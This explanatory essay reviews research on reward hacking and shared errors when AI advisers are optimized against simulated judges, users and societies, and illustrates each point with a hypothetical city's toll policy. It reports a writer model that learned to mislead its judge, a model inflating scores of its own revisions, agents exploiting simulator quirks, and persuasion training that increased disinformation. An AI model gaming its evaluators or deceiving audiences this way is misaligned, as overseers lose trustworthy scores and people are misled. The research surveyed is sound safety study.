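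With the largest reward models, the scores kept rising as the penalty fell. But when Eisenstein and colleagues had PaLM 2, a Google model that had not seen the preference data, compare the optimized answers with unoptimized ones, they found more cases in which training had made the answers worse. They conclude that a judge trained on the same preferences as the reward models can overestimate the results.

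Two models trained from different random seeds differ only slightly in lineage. An adviser and a simulator from different companies also differ in design and tuning, which could make their errors less alike. But the studies of exam questions and forecasts found strongly correlated errors across companies, so the T5 results don't set a lower limit on how much two companies' models have in common.

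### Habits that every reward model encouraged

Even reward models with separate pretraining shared errors, and reinforcement learning exploited them. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against groups of five reward models and against each reward model alone, then looked for features that had become much more common in the language models' outputs.

After training against the group, the writing models answered roughly 50 percent of requests for help with lists. In the preference data, lists made up about 8 percent of both the answers people preferred and those they rejected. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the researchers instead trained the models for factual accuracy on summaries of news articles, the summaries became short and omitted most numbers, since a vague summary contains few claims that could be false.

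Penalizing disagreement can't prevent this, because the reward models all gave these features high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the models in an ensemble tend to disagree about answers near the line between good and bad, but not about answers far from their training data, where they may all extrapolate in the same way. If people had preferred slightly longer summaries in the training examples, every reward model might score much longer ones even higher.

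In the same way, a whole panel of simulators could overrate the plan for a $90 toll with an enormous rebate.

### A check that missed the same flaw

Most of these models are now several years old, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer ones in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. They trained judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 family to reproduce its grades, then used reinforcement learning to train three other models, one from Meta's Llama family and two from Qwen, to write responses that those judges would score highly.

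When the judges graded without reasoning, the writers' gold grades rose and then fell, as in 2022, while the grades from their own judge kept rising. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the drop, but even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did not prevent it. Neither a KL penalty nor grading guides written by the gold judge helped.

The researchers also trained judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. The gold grades of writers trained with these judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. But when the researchers read the Llama writer's answers, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked and had learned to write text that misled the judge. The same method also misled GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, which preferred the Llama writer's answers to a baseline model's about 90 percent of the time in a creative-writing benchmark.

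Another comparison suggests why the gold judge missed the flaw. The researchers trained a second set of judges to reason, using only the gold judge's grades. Writers optimized against these judges got low grades from the gold judge, which made the exploitation visible. The two versions of the 4-billion-parameter judge had agreed with the gold judge about equally well on ordinary answers (86 and 85, where 100 is perfect agreement), so an accuracy test would hardly have distinguished them. But only the version that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning led to answers that got undeserved high grades from both it and the gold judge.

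A city could create the same problem by training its simulator on another model's explanations and later asking that model to check the winning policy. The adviser doesn't have to be related to the simulator or the checking model. The Llama writer produced the most successful deception while training against a Qwen judge, and the two Qwen writers did less well on the benchmark. Liu, Yu and colleagues suspect that the writers' results differed because their base models did.

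### When a common base helps

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports that separate lineage can also be a disadvantage. The researchers used reward models with a range of benchmark scores to train a writer by reinforcement learning. When the writer and the reward model came from different base models, the writer's later test results dropped significantly, and many of the top-scoring reward models failed to improve it. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on a different kind of prompt than the writer. In best-of-n selection, by contrast, reward models with higher benchmark scores tended to choose better answers.

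A plausible explanation is that in best-of-n selection, the reward model only ranks answers from the original writer. Reinforcement learning pushes the writer toward new kinds of answers, and a reward model built on a different base model may judge these less reliably. The benchmark measured the quality of the results, not how much error the models shared, so it can't confirm this explanation.

The result suggests that the city should use different models to train the adviser and to check the winning proposal. A simulator used for training may work better if it is built on the same base model as the adviser, but the reviewer should have as little in common with the adviser and simulator as possible. The finding comes from experiments on chatbots, though, and a city that only ranks finished proposals has less reason to want a shared base model.

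### One model as author and judge

An adviser can also search without any training, by revising a proposal in response to comments. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, studied this with 23 college application essays by real applicants. A language model, acting as judge, scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the same model, acting as author, rewrote it. After five rounds, they compared the judge's scores with those of 23 hired raters who had used the same grading guide. Three raters scored each version, and no rater saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

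When GPT-3.5 both revised and judged the essays, it scored them much higher than people did. Human scores fell in the last round, while GPT-3.5's scores stayed high. People saw steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation, and their scores for depth of ideas, details and style leveled off or declined. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and human scores rose in the later rounds.

When Pan and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to score each version separately, without the earlier drafts and comments, its scores stayed close to the human ones. They suggest that author and judge took the same shortcuts because they were the same model, but this result shows that a shared model was not enough.

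They then varied how much of the conversation the author and judge could see, showing each either one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and more so with three rounds than with one. When one saw more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but with only 23 essays in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest gap. The author and judge were always the same model, so the experiment tests the effect of a shared conversation, not of shared lineage.

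A city can easily apply this result by showing simulated residents only the current version of the charge, without the adviser's earlier drafts or its reasons for changing them, since real residents won't have read those either.

The separate scores are also relevant to *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to rate its own writing too highly. Pan and colleagues cite mixed evidence for this tendency, including one study that found only limited signs of it in chatbots. In the preference-leakage experiments, however, judges clearly favored models trained on the judges' own answers.

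Self-preference would matter most if the city compared proposals from different authors. If the simulator adds three points to everything the adviser writes, the ranking of the adviser's own drafts doesn't change. But an adviser's draft with 52 percent true approval would score 55 and beat a residents' association draft with 54 percent true approval.

### From answers to policies

The distance formula applies to policies as well as answers. If the adviser scores 160 random drafts of the charge, the distance d is 2.0. In the invented table, that is just short of the peak for the better reward model and past it for the worse one. To find out which case applies, the city would have to estimate α and β by surveying real residents about the winning drafts from a short, a medium and a long search, rather than rely on coefficients measured on chatbot answers.

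Some of the exploits in these experiments depended on the model being free to write anything, such as a longer answer, a list or a remark addressed to the judge. The city could block exploits that rely on persuasive wording by having the adviser fill in a fixed form with only the toll's price, exemptions and rebate, and showing the simulated residents nothing else. This would not help with version A of the toll, which scored too high because the simulator misjudged early-shift drivers.

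In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to policy. They built 72 simulated systems of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations with loopholes that authorities later closed. A Qwen3 model wrote plans for someone acting under the old rules. Google's Gemini 3 Flash translated each plan into actions, worked out their consequences from a fixed description of the system, and scored the outcome. The researchers asked the Qwen3 model for high scores but never told it to look for loopholes.

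A model trained with reinforcement learning rediscovered 61 percent of the known loopholes in the real regulations, while best-of-n selection found 54 percent with the same number of attempts. The comparison isn't quite even, because only the trained model received a growing list of loopholes that had been closed. But a model that received such a list without any training found 43 percent. If an adviser learns from the scores of its proposals, the number it has tried may therefore understate the strength of its search.

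Most of these loopholes were real flaws in the rules, so the simulated scores could be accurate even when the plans defeated the regulation's purpose. The errors came from what the score left out, as with the night buses. The experiment is weaker evidence about simulators that misjudge people, because Gemini applied a written description of the system and did not answer as individual residents.

Liu, Mou and colleagues also checked whether their model was exploiting Gemini's quirks. Human reviewers accepted about 90 percent of the actions Gemini had inferred from the plans, and the Qwen model could not reliably predict which of two plans Gemini would score higher. The second result is weak evidence against exploitation, because a search can exploit errors that the searcher can't predict, as best-of-n selection does whenever it keeps a winner with an inflated score.

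Fresh human feedback during the search could limit the damage. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect of retraining the reward model at regular intervals on people's judgments of the writer's latest answers. If α and β stayed the same and the distances added up, dividing a reinforcement-learning run into k stages would raise the final true score by βd log k. In the earlier example, with β at 0.2 and a distance of 7.4, four stages would add about 2.0 to a score of 1.5.

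The researchers did not test this prediction and expect it to fail if the stages become too short. The city would need a new survey about the adviser's latest drafts at each stage.

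## Experiments in which agents are trained on simulated people

The reward models in the chatbot experiments only scored finished answers. A simulated person can also reply, and the agent then has to deal with that reply. For example, an adviser could practice by explaining the congestion charge to simulated drivers, answering their objections and changing the exemptions as they talk. Researchers already train customer-service agents and writing assistants this way, and some have checked the results on other simulators or on people.

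### How an agent learns from simulated conversations

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical setup. One language model receives a goal taken from a real chat log, such as shortening a text, and role-plays a person with that goal. The assistant receives only the messages. After at most five exchanges, two other language models, which are given the goal, grade the conversation.

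The training algorithm compares several conversations about the same task. If conversation i earns the reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

The algorithm then makes the assistant's messages more likely in conversations with a positive advantage and less likely in those with a negative one. It can't distinguish conversations that went well because the assistant was helpful from those that went well because the simulated user was easy to please.

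Testing an agent with another simulator or a person can show whether it has learned the task or the first simulator's habits. Its performance should hold up in the first case and drop in the second. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (2026) similarly distinguishes mastering a simulator for its own sake from using it as a stand-in for the real world. It warns that methods that train on many parallel copies of a simulator suit only the first purpose, although their results can look impressive.

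Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a limit on how far a simulator can mislead. Let H be the number of turns, R the largest possible reward per turn, and δᵢ the difference between simulated and real replies at turn i, measured by adding up the absolute differences in their probabilities. For a given agent, the average total reward with the simulator differs from the average with people by at most

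R · Σᵢ (H − i) δᵢ, where i runs from 0 to H − 1.

The formula includes the weight H − i because an unrealistic reply can affect the rest of the conversation. If δ is the same at every turn, the limit is R · δ · H(H + 1)/2, so doubling the length of a conversation roughly quadruples it. With δ at 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit for five turns is 1.5, out of a maximum total reward of 5. For 20 turns it is 21, which is more than the maximum total reward of 20, so the formula no longer rules anything out.

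The limit also requires δ to be measured in this agent's conversations with real people. Training changes the agent and may lead it into situations where the simulator is less realistic. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an assistant proposes a badly flawed edit to a document. A person would reject it, but an overly agreeable simulator accepts it and compliments the assistant. If this happens often, the assistant learns to rely on the simulator's approval instead of improving its edits.

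### Overfitting to one simulated customer

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent learns worse habits from a more predictable simulator. The agent handled customer-service tasks, and its reward depended on whether the company's database ended up in the correct state. Because this check was exact, any misleading influence had to come from the simulated customer.

They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with customers simulated by DeepSeek-V3.2, an open Chinese model. One training run used a sampling temperature of 0.1 and the other used 1.0. Temperature controls how often a model departs from its most likely output. If a model picks one word 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent at a temperature of 1.0, it picks the first word 98 percent of the time at 0.1.

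The agent trained with low-temperature customers earned higher rewards in training and improved faster. Its score stayed high in tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. But when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played the customer, its score on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with high-temperature customers earned less in training, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or rose, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

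Zeng and colleagues think the low-temperature agent had learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favorable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. The pattern of scores fits this explanation but doesn't identify the phrasings. A developer who tested only with the original simulator would have seen no reason to stop training.

The agent and the simulator came from different companies, so this overfitting did not require shared lineage. Training against a simulator can itself create shared error. A city might choose an adviser from another company because the adviser's errors are fairly independent of the simulator's, and then lose much of that independence by training the adviser on simulated residents. A copy of the adviser saved before this training would be a better reviewer.

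### Why a typical user is a poor training partner

Language models tend to give one typical response far more often than people do, which researchers call mode collapse. Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* that this causes *simulator collapse*, in which an agent trained against such a model learns narrow strategies that exploit its dominant response. They report that these strategies transfer poorly to unseen simulators and to real users.

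Suppose 60 percent of real customers know their booking number, while 95 percent of simulated customers do. A brisk agent that only asks for the number succeeds with 95 percent of the customers who know it and 20 percent of those who don't. A patient agent that offers other ways to find the booking succeeds with 85 percent of customers, whether or not they know the number.

| | Success with simulated customers | Success with real customers |
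|---|---|---|
| Brisk agent | 91% | 65% |
| Patient agent | 85% | 85% |

In this invented example, training on the simulator favors the brisk agent because the simulator gets the mix of customers wrong, even if it portrays each kind perfectly. Sampling at a temperature of 1.0 wouldn't correct the mix if 95 percent is already the model's frequency at that temperature. A lower temperature would make the simulated customers even more alike.

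### Gains that people did not notice

Suh and colleagues tested their assistants on simulators and people. They trained copies of one small Qwen assistant with different simulated users, keeping the judges and the training method the same. One simulated user was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model told to role-play a person. Another was the same model further trained on the human messages in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots.

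The judges' scores run from 0 to 100. The last row comes from a study in which 283 participants wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two assistants side by side.

| Tested with | Untrained assistant | Trained on role-played user | Trained on user model based on human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| User model based on human data | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
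| Second such model, not used in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| People (share preferring it to the untrained assistant) | n/a | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training on the role-played user raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that user and by 12 points with the other two simulators. But people showed no clear preference for the trained assistant over the untrained one (the 95 percent confidence interval was 46.5 to 54.9 percent). A developer who saw only the simulator scores would conclude that more than half of the improvement had transferred.

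The judges may explain part of this difference. The two models that graded the training conversations also graded the tests with simulators, so the assistant could have kept 12 points by writing in a way those judges rated highly. When Suh and colleagues used three other models as judges on tasks from real conversations, the trained assistant beat the untrained one 55.4 percent of the time, which suggests a small improvement. The human study also covered only writing tasks.

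The simulators based on human data identified the better assistant. They scored the assistant trained on human data about ten points higher than the other trained assistant, and people preferred it 57.3 percent of the time. The role-played user rated the two almost equally. Suh and colleagues suggest that testing across simulators can be a practical substitute for testing with people. Their results support using such tests to rank assistants, provided some of the simulators learned from human behavior, but not to estimate how much people will benefit.

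A larger simulator produced a significantly better assistant when it was trained on human data, but not when it was a role-playing model. With the larger simulator trained on human data, the assistant's win rate over the untrained assistant rose from 68.4 to 75.0 percent in the tests on real tasks. The choice of simulator mattered most for creative writing and made no significant difference in math or coding. Discussing a toll with residents is more like the writing tasks, because the right answer depends on what people want.

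### Simulators that agree with each other

Switching simulators can't expose a tendency that both simulators share. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-5.5 agent on customer-service tasks with different users, without training it on any of them. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with real people. When the customers were played by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, frontier models from three different companies, it succeeded in 82.4 to 84.4 percent.

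All of these simulators overstated the agent's success rate with people by about 19 to 21 points. Switching between them would change the rate by at most two points, so the agent would look reliable.

Phan and colleagues attribute such errors to how developers train assistants. A model that has learned to be helpful and explicit also plays a helpful and explicit customer, while real customers may be vague or impatient. According to Phan and colleagues, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated users differ systematically from real ones in how they disclose information and in how ambiguous, frustrated and difficult they are.

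Simulators can also be too difficult. When two smaller Qwen models without such assistant training played the customer, the agent's success rate fell to about 48 percent. An even mix of easy and difficult simulators would give roughly 66 percent, close to the human figure, but nobody could have chosen that mix without knowing the human figure first.

For the imaginary city, a second simulator is therefore a useful test of overfitting but a weak test of realism. If an adviser's proposal loses support when another company's model simulates the residents, the adviser has probably learned something peculiar to the first model. Even if support holds up, both models may be simulating residents who unrealistically read every leaflet and trust the city to send the rebate.

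### More varied and more difficult users

Phan and colleagues built their simulator, MIMESIS, to be less cooperative. Its larger version has 9 billion parameters. They first trained it to predict human users' next messages, using 21.2 million examples. They then trained it on 2,155 conversations in which people had recorded why they sent each message and how they reacted to the answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 realistic behaviors, such as judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned, adding requirements halfway through, and ignoring a question.

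One agent was trained on MIMESIS and another on GPT-5.5 with the same algorithm. Both were then tested with nine simulated users that neither had encountered in training, across eight task environments, three of them also new to the agents. The agent trained on MIMESIS did better with all nine users, averaging 29.54 against 26.10. Its lead ranged from 1.46 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.55 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its average rose to 31.09 with the addition of a coaching model, which used the simulator's private thoughts and next message to write notes on how the agent could have answered better.

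One of the nine simulated users was GPT-5.6. With this user, the agent trained on GPT-5.5 trailed the agent trained on MIMESIS by 4.25 points, more than its average deficit of 3.44. It should have done relatively well if it had learned habits from GPT-5.5 that OpenAI's models share. This single comparison gives no sign that an agent benefits when its training and test simulators come from the same company. However, the two training simulators were not fully independent, because GPT-5.5 had served as a judge during MIMESIS's training.

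Phan and colleagues claim that training on MIMESIS transfers to other simulators, not that it transfers to people. Five of the nine test users were general-purpose models of the kind that had been too cooperative in the customer-service test. The better scores are encouraging mainly because Suh and colleagues found that an assistant trained on a simulator based on human data also did better with people.

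Other researchers try to make simulated users more varied. Zeng and colleagues recommend simulators built on different base models, with diverse personas and users who interrupt, but they tested only the change in temperature. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) uses an evolutionary search to find personas that behave like people and cover a wide range of behavior. The search raised a score combining these goals by 27.7 points on one dataset and 72.4 on another, while simply asking a model to write personas raised it only slightly. However, part of the score comes from a model that rates how human a persona seems, so the search may also select for that model's errors.

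In *EAU* (2026), the simulated user follows explicit rules with probability ε and is otherwise played by a language model. During training, another AI agent can revise the rules, the value of ε, and the language model's temperature and persona. A rule-based user can't volunteer information the way a language model tends to, but rules that an AI writes may reflect the same mistaken ideas about people.

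Using varied simulators, like averaging scores, does not remove the errors that all the simulators share. To correct those errors, the developer needs data from people. Suh and colleagues and Phan and colleagues both trained their simulators on such data. The data can go out of date as the assistant is trained, because people wrote their messages in response to earlier chatbots. Suh and colleagues therefore warn that a simulator has to remain realistic as the assistant changes.

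### Winning over simulated customers, voters and readers

An adviser can learn to please simulated people without a long conversation. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that would beat a rival's. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personas, who each read two messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose between the messages.

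The first training method fine-tuned each model on whichever of two messages most of the audience preferred. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of both messages. Models trained with text feedback won slightly more support on average. But an adviser trained this way would learn how the simulator represents residents, including its errors.

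To measure deception, El and Zou gave GPT-4o each message together with the product description, candidate biography or news article it was based on, and asked whether the message contained a particular kind of harmful content. They averaged three runs and had human evaluators check GPT-4o's accuracy. The table gives the rates of harmful content before and after training with text feedback.

| Task | Measure | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 |
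|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Wins against untrained model | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Wins against untrained model | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Wins against untrained model | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
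| | Encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell. El and Zou emphasize relative increases, such as 188.6 percent more disinformation in Qwen's posts, but that is a rise of about three percentage points. Their summary of the election results pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3 percent rise in disinformation under the first training method. Llama's own rise was slightly larger, at 26.2 percent.

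GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini come from the same developer, so the model that checked for deception may have missed some of the claims that fooled the audience. The human check makes it less likely that the model missed many. A more basic problem is that the score did not measure honesty. The simulated audience saw only the messages, not the facts behind them, so it could penalize a false claim only if it sounded implausible.

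The only test with real people concerned sales, so the voting results come from simulation alone. Participants compared product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after text-feedback training and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, nearly the same as the 55.9 percent in the simulation. Gains from training on simulated people can therefore carry over to real people. The messages were short and the training was brief, which may have left little room for overfitting.

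The match covers only how appealing a description is, since nobody bought or used the product. The city would face the same limit if it trained its adviser to win support for the charge. The adviser might learn to promise faster commutes and prompt rebates, and a survey taken before the charge begins could match the simulated approval to within about a percentage point. But true value is approval a year after the charge begins, when residents will know how long their commutes take and whether the rebate has arrived.

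## Demonstrations that search for policies in a simulated society

The agents that trained on simulated customers and voters learned what to say to them. Some research systems go further and change the rules that simulated people live under, such as their taxes, in search of a higher score. The imaginary city's adviser would adjust the congestion charge in much the same way.

### One model as planner and taxpayers

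In *LLM Economist*, 100 simulated workers decide how many hours to work each week, and a planner sets their income tax. Each worker has a short biography and a fixed skill level, drawn from a distribution that fits American census data. One worker is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success, and another is a teacher who considers taxes a civic duty. The planner and the workers reason in words, unlike those in the earlier AI Economist, which relied on reinforcement learning. In *LLM Economist*, the planner and all the workers run on the same language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

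At the start of each simulated tax year, the planner can raise or lower the rate in each of the seven federal tax brackets by up to 20 percentage points. The workers then adjust their hours over 128 steps, while the program taxes their income and returns the revenue in equal shares. Before its next revision, the planner receives summaries of incomes and welfare, along with the best tax rates it has tried so far. A standard run of 3,000 steps allows about 23 revisions, and the longest runs of 6,000 steps allow about 46.

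The planner tries to maximize

welfare = Σ uᵢ / zᵢ,

where zᵢ is worker i's income before tax and uᵢ is that worker's utility. Dividing by income gives more weight to poorer workers. Utility rises with income after tax and falls with hours worked. In the experiment with seven brackets, it also includes a penalty for workers who are dissatisfied with their taxes, which can cut their utility in half. The language model decides whether each worker is satisfied.

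The researchers compared the planner's final rates with the US rates for 2024 and with rates based on the work of the economist Emmanuel Saez. His formula for the tax rate at a given income is

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a · e),

where G measures how much society values extra income for people above that level, a describes how incomes are distributed there, and e is the elasticity, or how strongly people's earnings respond when they keep a larger share of them.

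With seven tax brackets, the researchers couldn't estimate a single elasticity, so they tried variations on the planner's own rates and kept the best one. Welfare was 93 percent higher under the planner's rates than under US rates, and 114 percent higher under the best variation. In a second experiment, with three brackets and no satisfaction penalty, they used Saez's formula, and its rates also scored higher than the planner's. According to the paper's abstract, the planner improves on Saez's approach, but it scored lower in both experiments.

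### Where planner and workers could be wrong together

The program calculates taxes and rebates exactly, so the model's assumptions about people affect the score through the workers' hours and satisfaction. In one example, an entrepreneur earning about $180,000 is satisfied because he or she keeps at least 65 percent of the next dollar earned and pays less than 25 percent of total income in tax. The example doesn't tie these thresholds to the views of real entrepreneurs.

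The satisfaction verdicts had a large effect. For one representative worker, dissatisfaction initially lowered utility by about 30,000 units, and the planner had removed almost all of that loss by the final year. At least part of the improvement therefore came from finding taxes that the language model rated acceptable.

The planner runs on the same model as the workers, so it may also expect them to react the way the simulation makes them react. In a version where workers elect the planner, one candidate reasons that founders will support lower rates in the middle brackets and that teachers "won't oppose a modest hike at the very top." If real teachers would oppose that increase, the simulated teachers might still vote as the candidate predicted, and the election result would make the mistaken prediction look correct.

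The following example uses invented numbers. It ignores the income weights and assumes that dissatisfaction halves a worker's utility.

| | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility if everyone is satisfied | 100 | 90 |
| Simulated workers who are dissatisfied | 10% | 20% |
| Real workers who are dissatisfied | 60% | 20% |
| **Simulated welfare** | **95** | **81** |
| **True welfare** | **70** | **81** |

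In the simulation, plan X raises welfare by 17 percent compared with plan Y, but in reality it would lower welfare by 14 percent. A planner that makes the same assumption as the simulator about what workers will accept would have no basis for flagging this result, while one with different errors might flag the predicted satisfaction as too high.

The reported gain of 93 percent couldn't reveal a mistake like this, because the researchers tested every set of rates on the same simulated workers. The comparison with US rates also favors the planner, since it searched for rates that scored well with these workers and the US rates weren't chosen that way.

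The Saez rates don't provide an independent check either. With three brackets, the researchers estimated the elasticity from the simulated workers. Suppose G is 0.2, a is 2, and real workers have an elasticity of 0.5. If simulated workers responded half as strongly, the established formula would recommend a rate of 62 percent instead of 44 percent. With seven brackets, the "Saez" rates came from a longer search on the same score, so some or all of their extra welfare could be overstatement.

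The welfare formula also has a flaw that doesn't depend on the language model. As written, it divides each worker's utility by their current income, so a worker's weight rises when their income falls. If someone's income falls from $50,000 to $40,000 and their utility falls from 10,000 to 9,000, they are worse off, but their contribution to the score rises from 0.2 to 0.225. A long enough search could find policies that raise the score in this way while making workers worse off.

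A search of 23 revisions is short by the standards of the earlier calculations. If the city compared 23 random drafts of its charge, the average overstatement would be about 5.5 points, versus 9.2 points for 1,000 drafts. But the planner learns from its earlier results, so the number of revisions understates how hard it searches.

The researchers also tried other models. The simulated economy reached 90 percent of its maximum welfare with Llama and 98 percent with OpenAI's GPT-4o. This comparison can't show whether shared lineage matters, because they changed the model for the planner and the workers together. Pairing a Llama planner with GPT-4o workers, and the reverse, would show whether a planner does better with workers that use the same model.

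### A planner that predicts how households react

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TaxAgent*, built a similar system with 50 simulated households over 120 months. The households decide how much to work and spend, and review their past decisions every three months. A government agent repeatedly adjusts the tax rates. The score is equality multiplied by average wealth, where equality is one minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. The agent's taxes scored about as well as US rates and Saez's formula over the first 40 months, and better than both for the rest of the simulation.

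Both the government and the households run on qwen-turbo, a model from Alibaba. Wang, Fang and colleagues explain that the government bases its decisions partly on economic data and partly on what the model learned in training, including how households react to taxes. They consider this an advantage over formulas with rigid assumptions. But the simulated households' reactions come from the same training. If the model is wrong about how families respond to a tax cut, the government will expect the wrong response and the households will produce it.

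The system also outperformed the alternatives with a second language model, which makes it less likely that the result is specific to qwen-turbo. But the score still came from simulated households, so the second test can't rule out a mistake that both models make.

Inflation, like the night buses in the earlier example, was not part of the score. It settled at about 8 percent, higher than under Saez's formula. The researchers call 8 percent healthy compared with the volatile inflation in their untaxed economy, though real households might not consider it healthy.

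### An algorithm that learns from simulated users

A city might try to avoid shared error by using a planner that isn't a language model. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses such a planner for a simulated social media platform. The planner is a bandit algorithm, which tries options, observes the rewards, and balances repeating what worked against exploring something new. It decides which posts to show to which users, or how visible each user's posts should be. The simulated users are copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that the researchers trained on the behavior of real Twitter users.

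In one experiment, the algorithm received rewards when users with opposing views interacted without toxic replies. Such exchanges rose from 4 to 56 percent of all interactions, and average toxicity fell by about 30 percent. In another, it reduced a false claim's reach from 40 to 24 percent by limiting the visibility of posts.

The algorithm starts with almost no assumptions about how people react, so it shares little lineage with the simulated users. But it learns how people react entirely from those users, so it would be no better as a second opinion than an adviser trained on simulated residents.

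Huang and colleagues compared their simulated users with real ones. After training, the simulated users chose the same action as the real user 66 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent before training and 36 percent for random choices. However, the real users' actions date from 2020 and reflect what Twitter showed them then. A search for a better policy changes what users see, and the comparison doesn't show how real users would respond to that change. The reported improvements in debate and misinformation come only from the simulation.

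The new recommendations also had a side effect that the reward did not measure. The simulated users debated anti-abortion legislation, and their average opinion, on a scale from −1 (opposed) to 1 (in favor), was 0.38 under the new recommendations, compared with 0.01 under the original ones. A simpler bandit algorithm achieved nearly as many exchanges between opposing sides (50 percent) with an average opinion of 0.03, though its users were more toxic. A platform that judged the recommendations only by the reward could have shifted public opinion on abortion without intending to.

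### Two billion combinations of measures

The largest set of options comes from Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*. They looked for policies against three harms from AI in the news media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested the individual measures, such as teaching digital literacy or requiring publishers to disclose their use of AI. A policy can include or omit each of the 31 measures against political manipulation, which gives 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, combinations. Excluding the nine measures that at least one expert considered unworkable leaves about 4.2 million.

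Scoring every combination would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm. For political manipulation, it started with about 200 random combinations and scored them. It then mixed parts of the better ones to produce a new generation, made occasional random changes, and always kept the three best. The search ended when it stopped finding improvements. Each run took a couple of days and cost between $60 and $180.

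The score has three parts:

score = α · (harm reduction) − β · (cost) + γ · (public support).

The researchers, acting as experts, estimated the cost of each measure, and members of the public rated how much they agreed with it and how urgent it was. To estimate the harm reduction, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite three short stories about the harm as if the chosen measures were law. The model then rated how severe the harm was in the new stories and how many people it affected.

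In one original story, a laborer reads an AI-generated article claiming that drinking pesticide helps with weight loss, and he considers trying it. In the version rewritten under eight new measures, the article carries a label saying that AI helped to write it. The laborer still finds such headlines tempting, but the story no longer mentions him considering the pesticide. The policy depends on whether a label would have stopped him, and the only answer here comes from the story o3-mini wrote.

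The researchers compared o3-mini's ratings of 18 stories with those of 109 people and found correlations of 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for the number of people affected. Because there were only 18 stories, the 95 percent confidence interval for the severity correlation is wide, at roughly 0.52 to 0.92. A more serious limitation is that people judged how bad the events in each story were, not whether the new laws would lead to them. If o3-mini overestimates how well labels work, it will write stories in which they work, and its ratings of those stories can still match people's ratings.

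Barnett and colleagues argue that even if o3-mini favors its own writing, this would not affect the search, because scores are relative. That is true if o3-mini gives every rewritten story the same bonus, but not if it overestimates how well labels work. The researchers also compared o3-mini with two Claude models, whose ratings were lower overall, but the reductions in harm were not significantly different. This is some evidence against a bias peculiar to o3-mini's ratings, but a similar average reduction doesn't show that the models would rank the combinations the same way.

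The human parts of the score made a large difference. The algorithm chose 11 measures on average when the score included only harm reduction, but usually chose one when all three parts had equal weight. In runs that ignored cost, two thirds of the results included at least one unworkable measure, such as a ban on using AI to misrepresent facts. Repeated runs also tended to produce different combinations with similar scores, so a small error in the ratings could determine which combination scores highest.

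### The four systems side by side

| System | Proposer | Simulator | Lineage | Search strength | Score | Check outside the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Economist* | Llama 3.1 8B | 100 workers on Llama 3.1 8B | Same model | About 23 to 46 revisions | Utility, weighted toward low earners | Incomes fit census data |
| Wang, Fang and colleagues | qwen-turbo | 50 households on qwen-turbo | Same model | Repeated revisions over 120 months | Equality times average wealth | General agreement with economic research |
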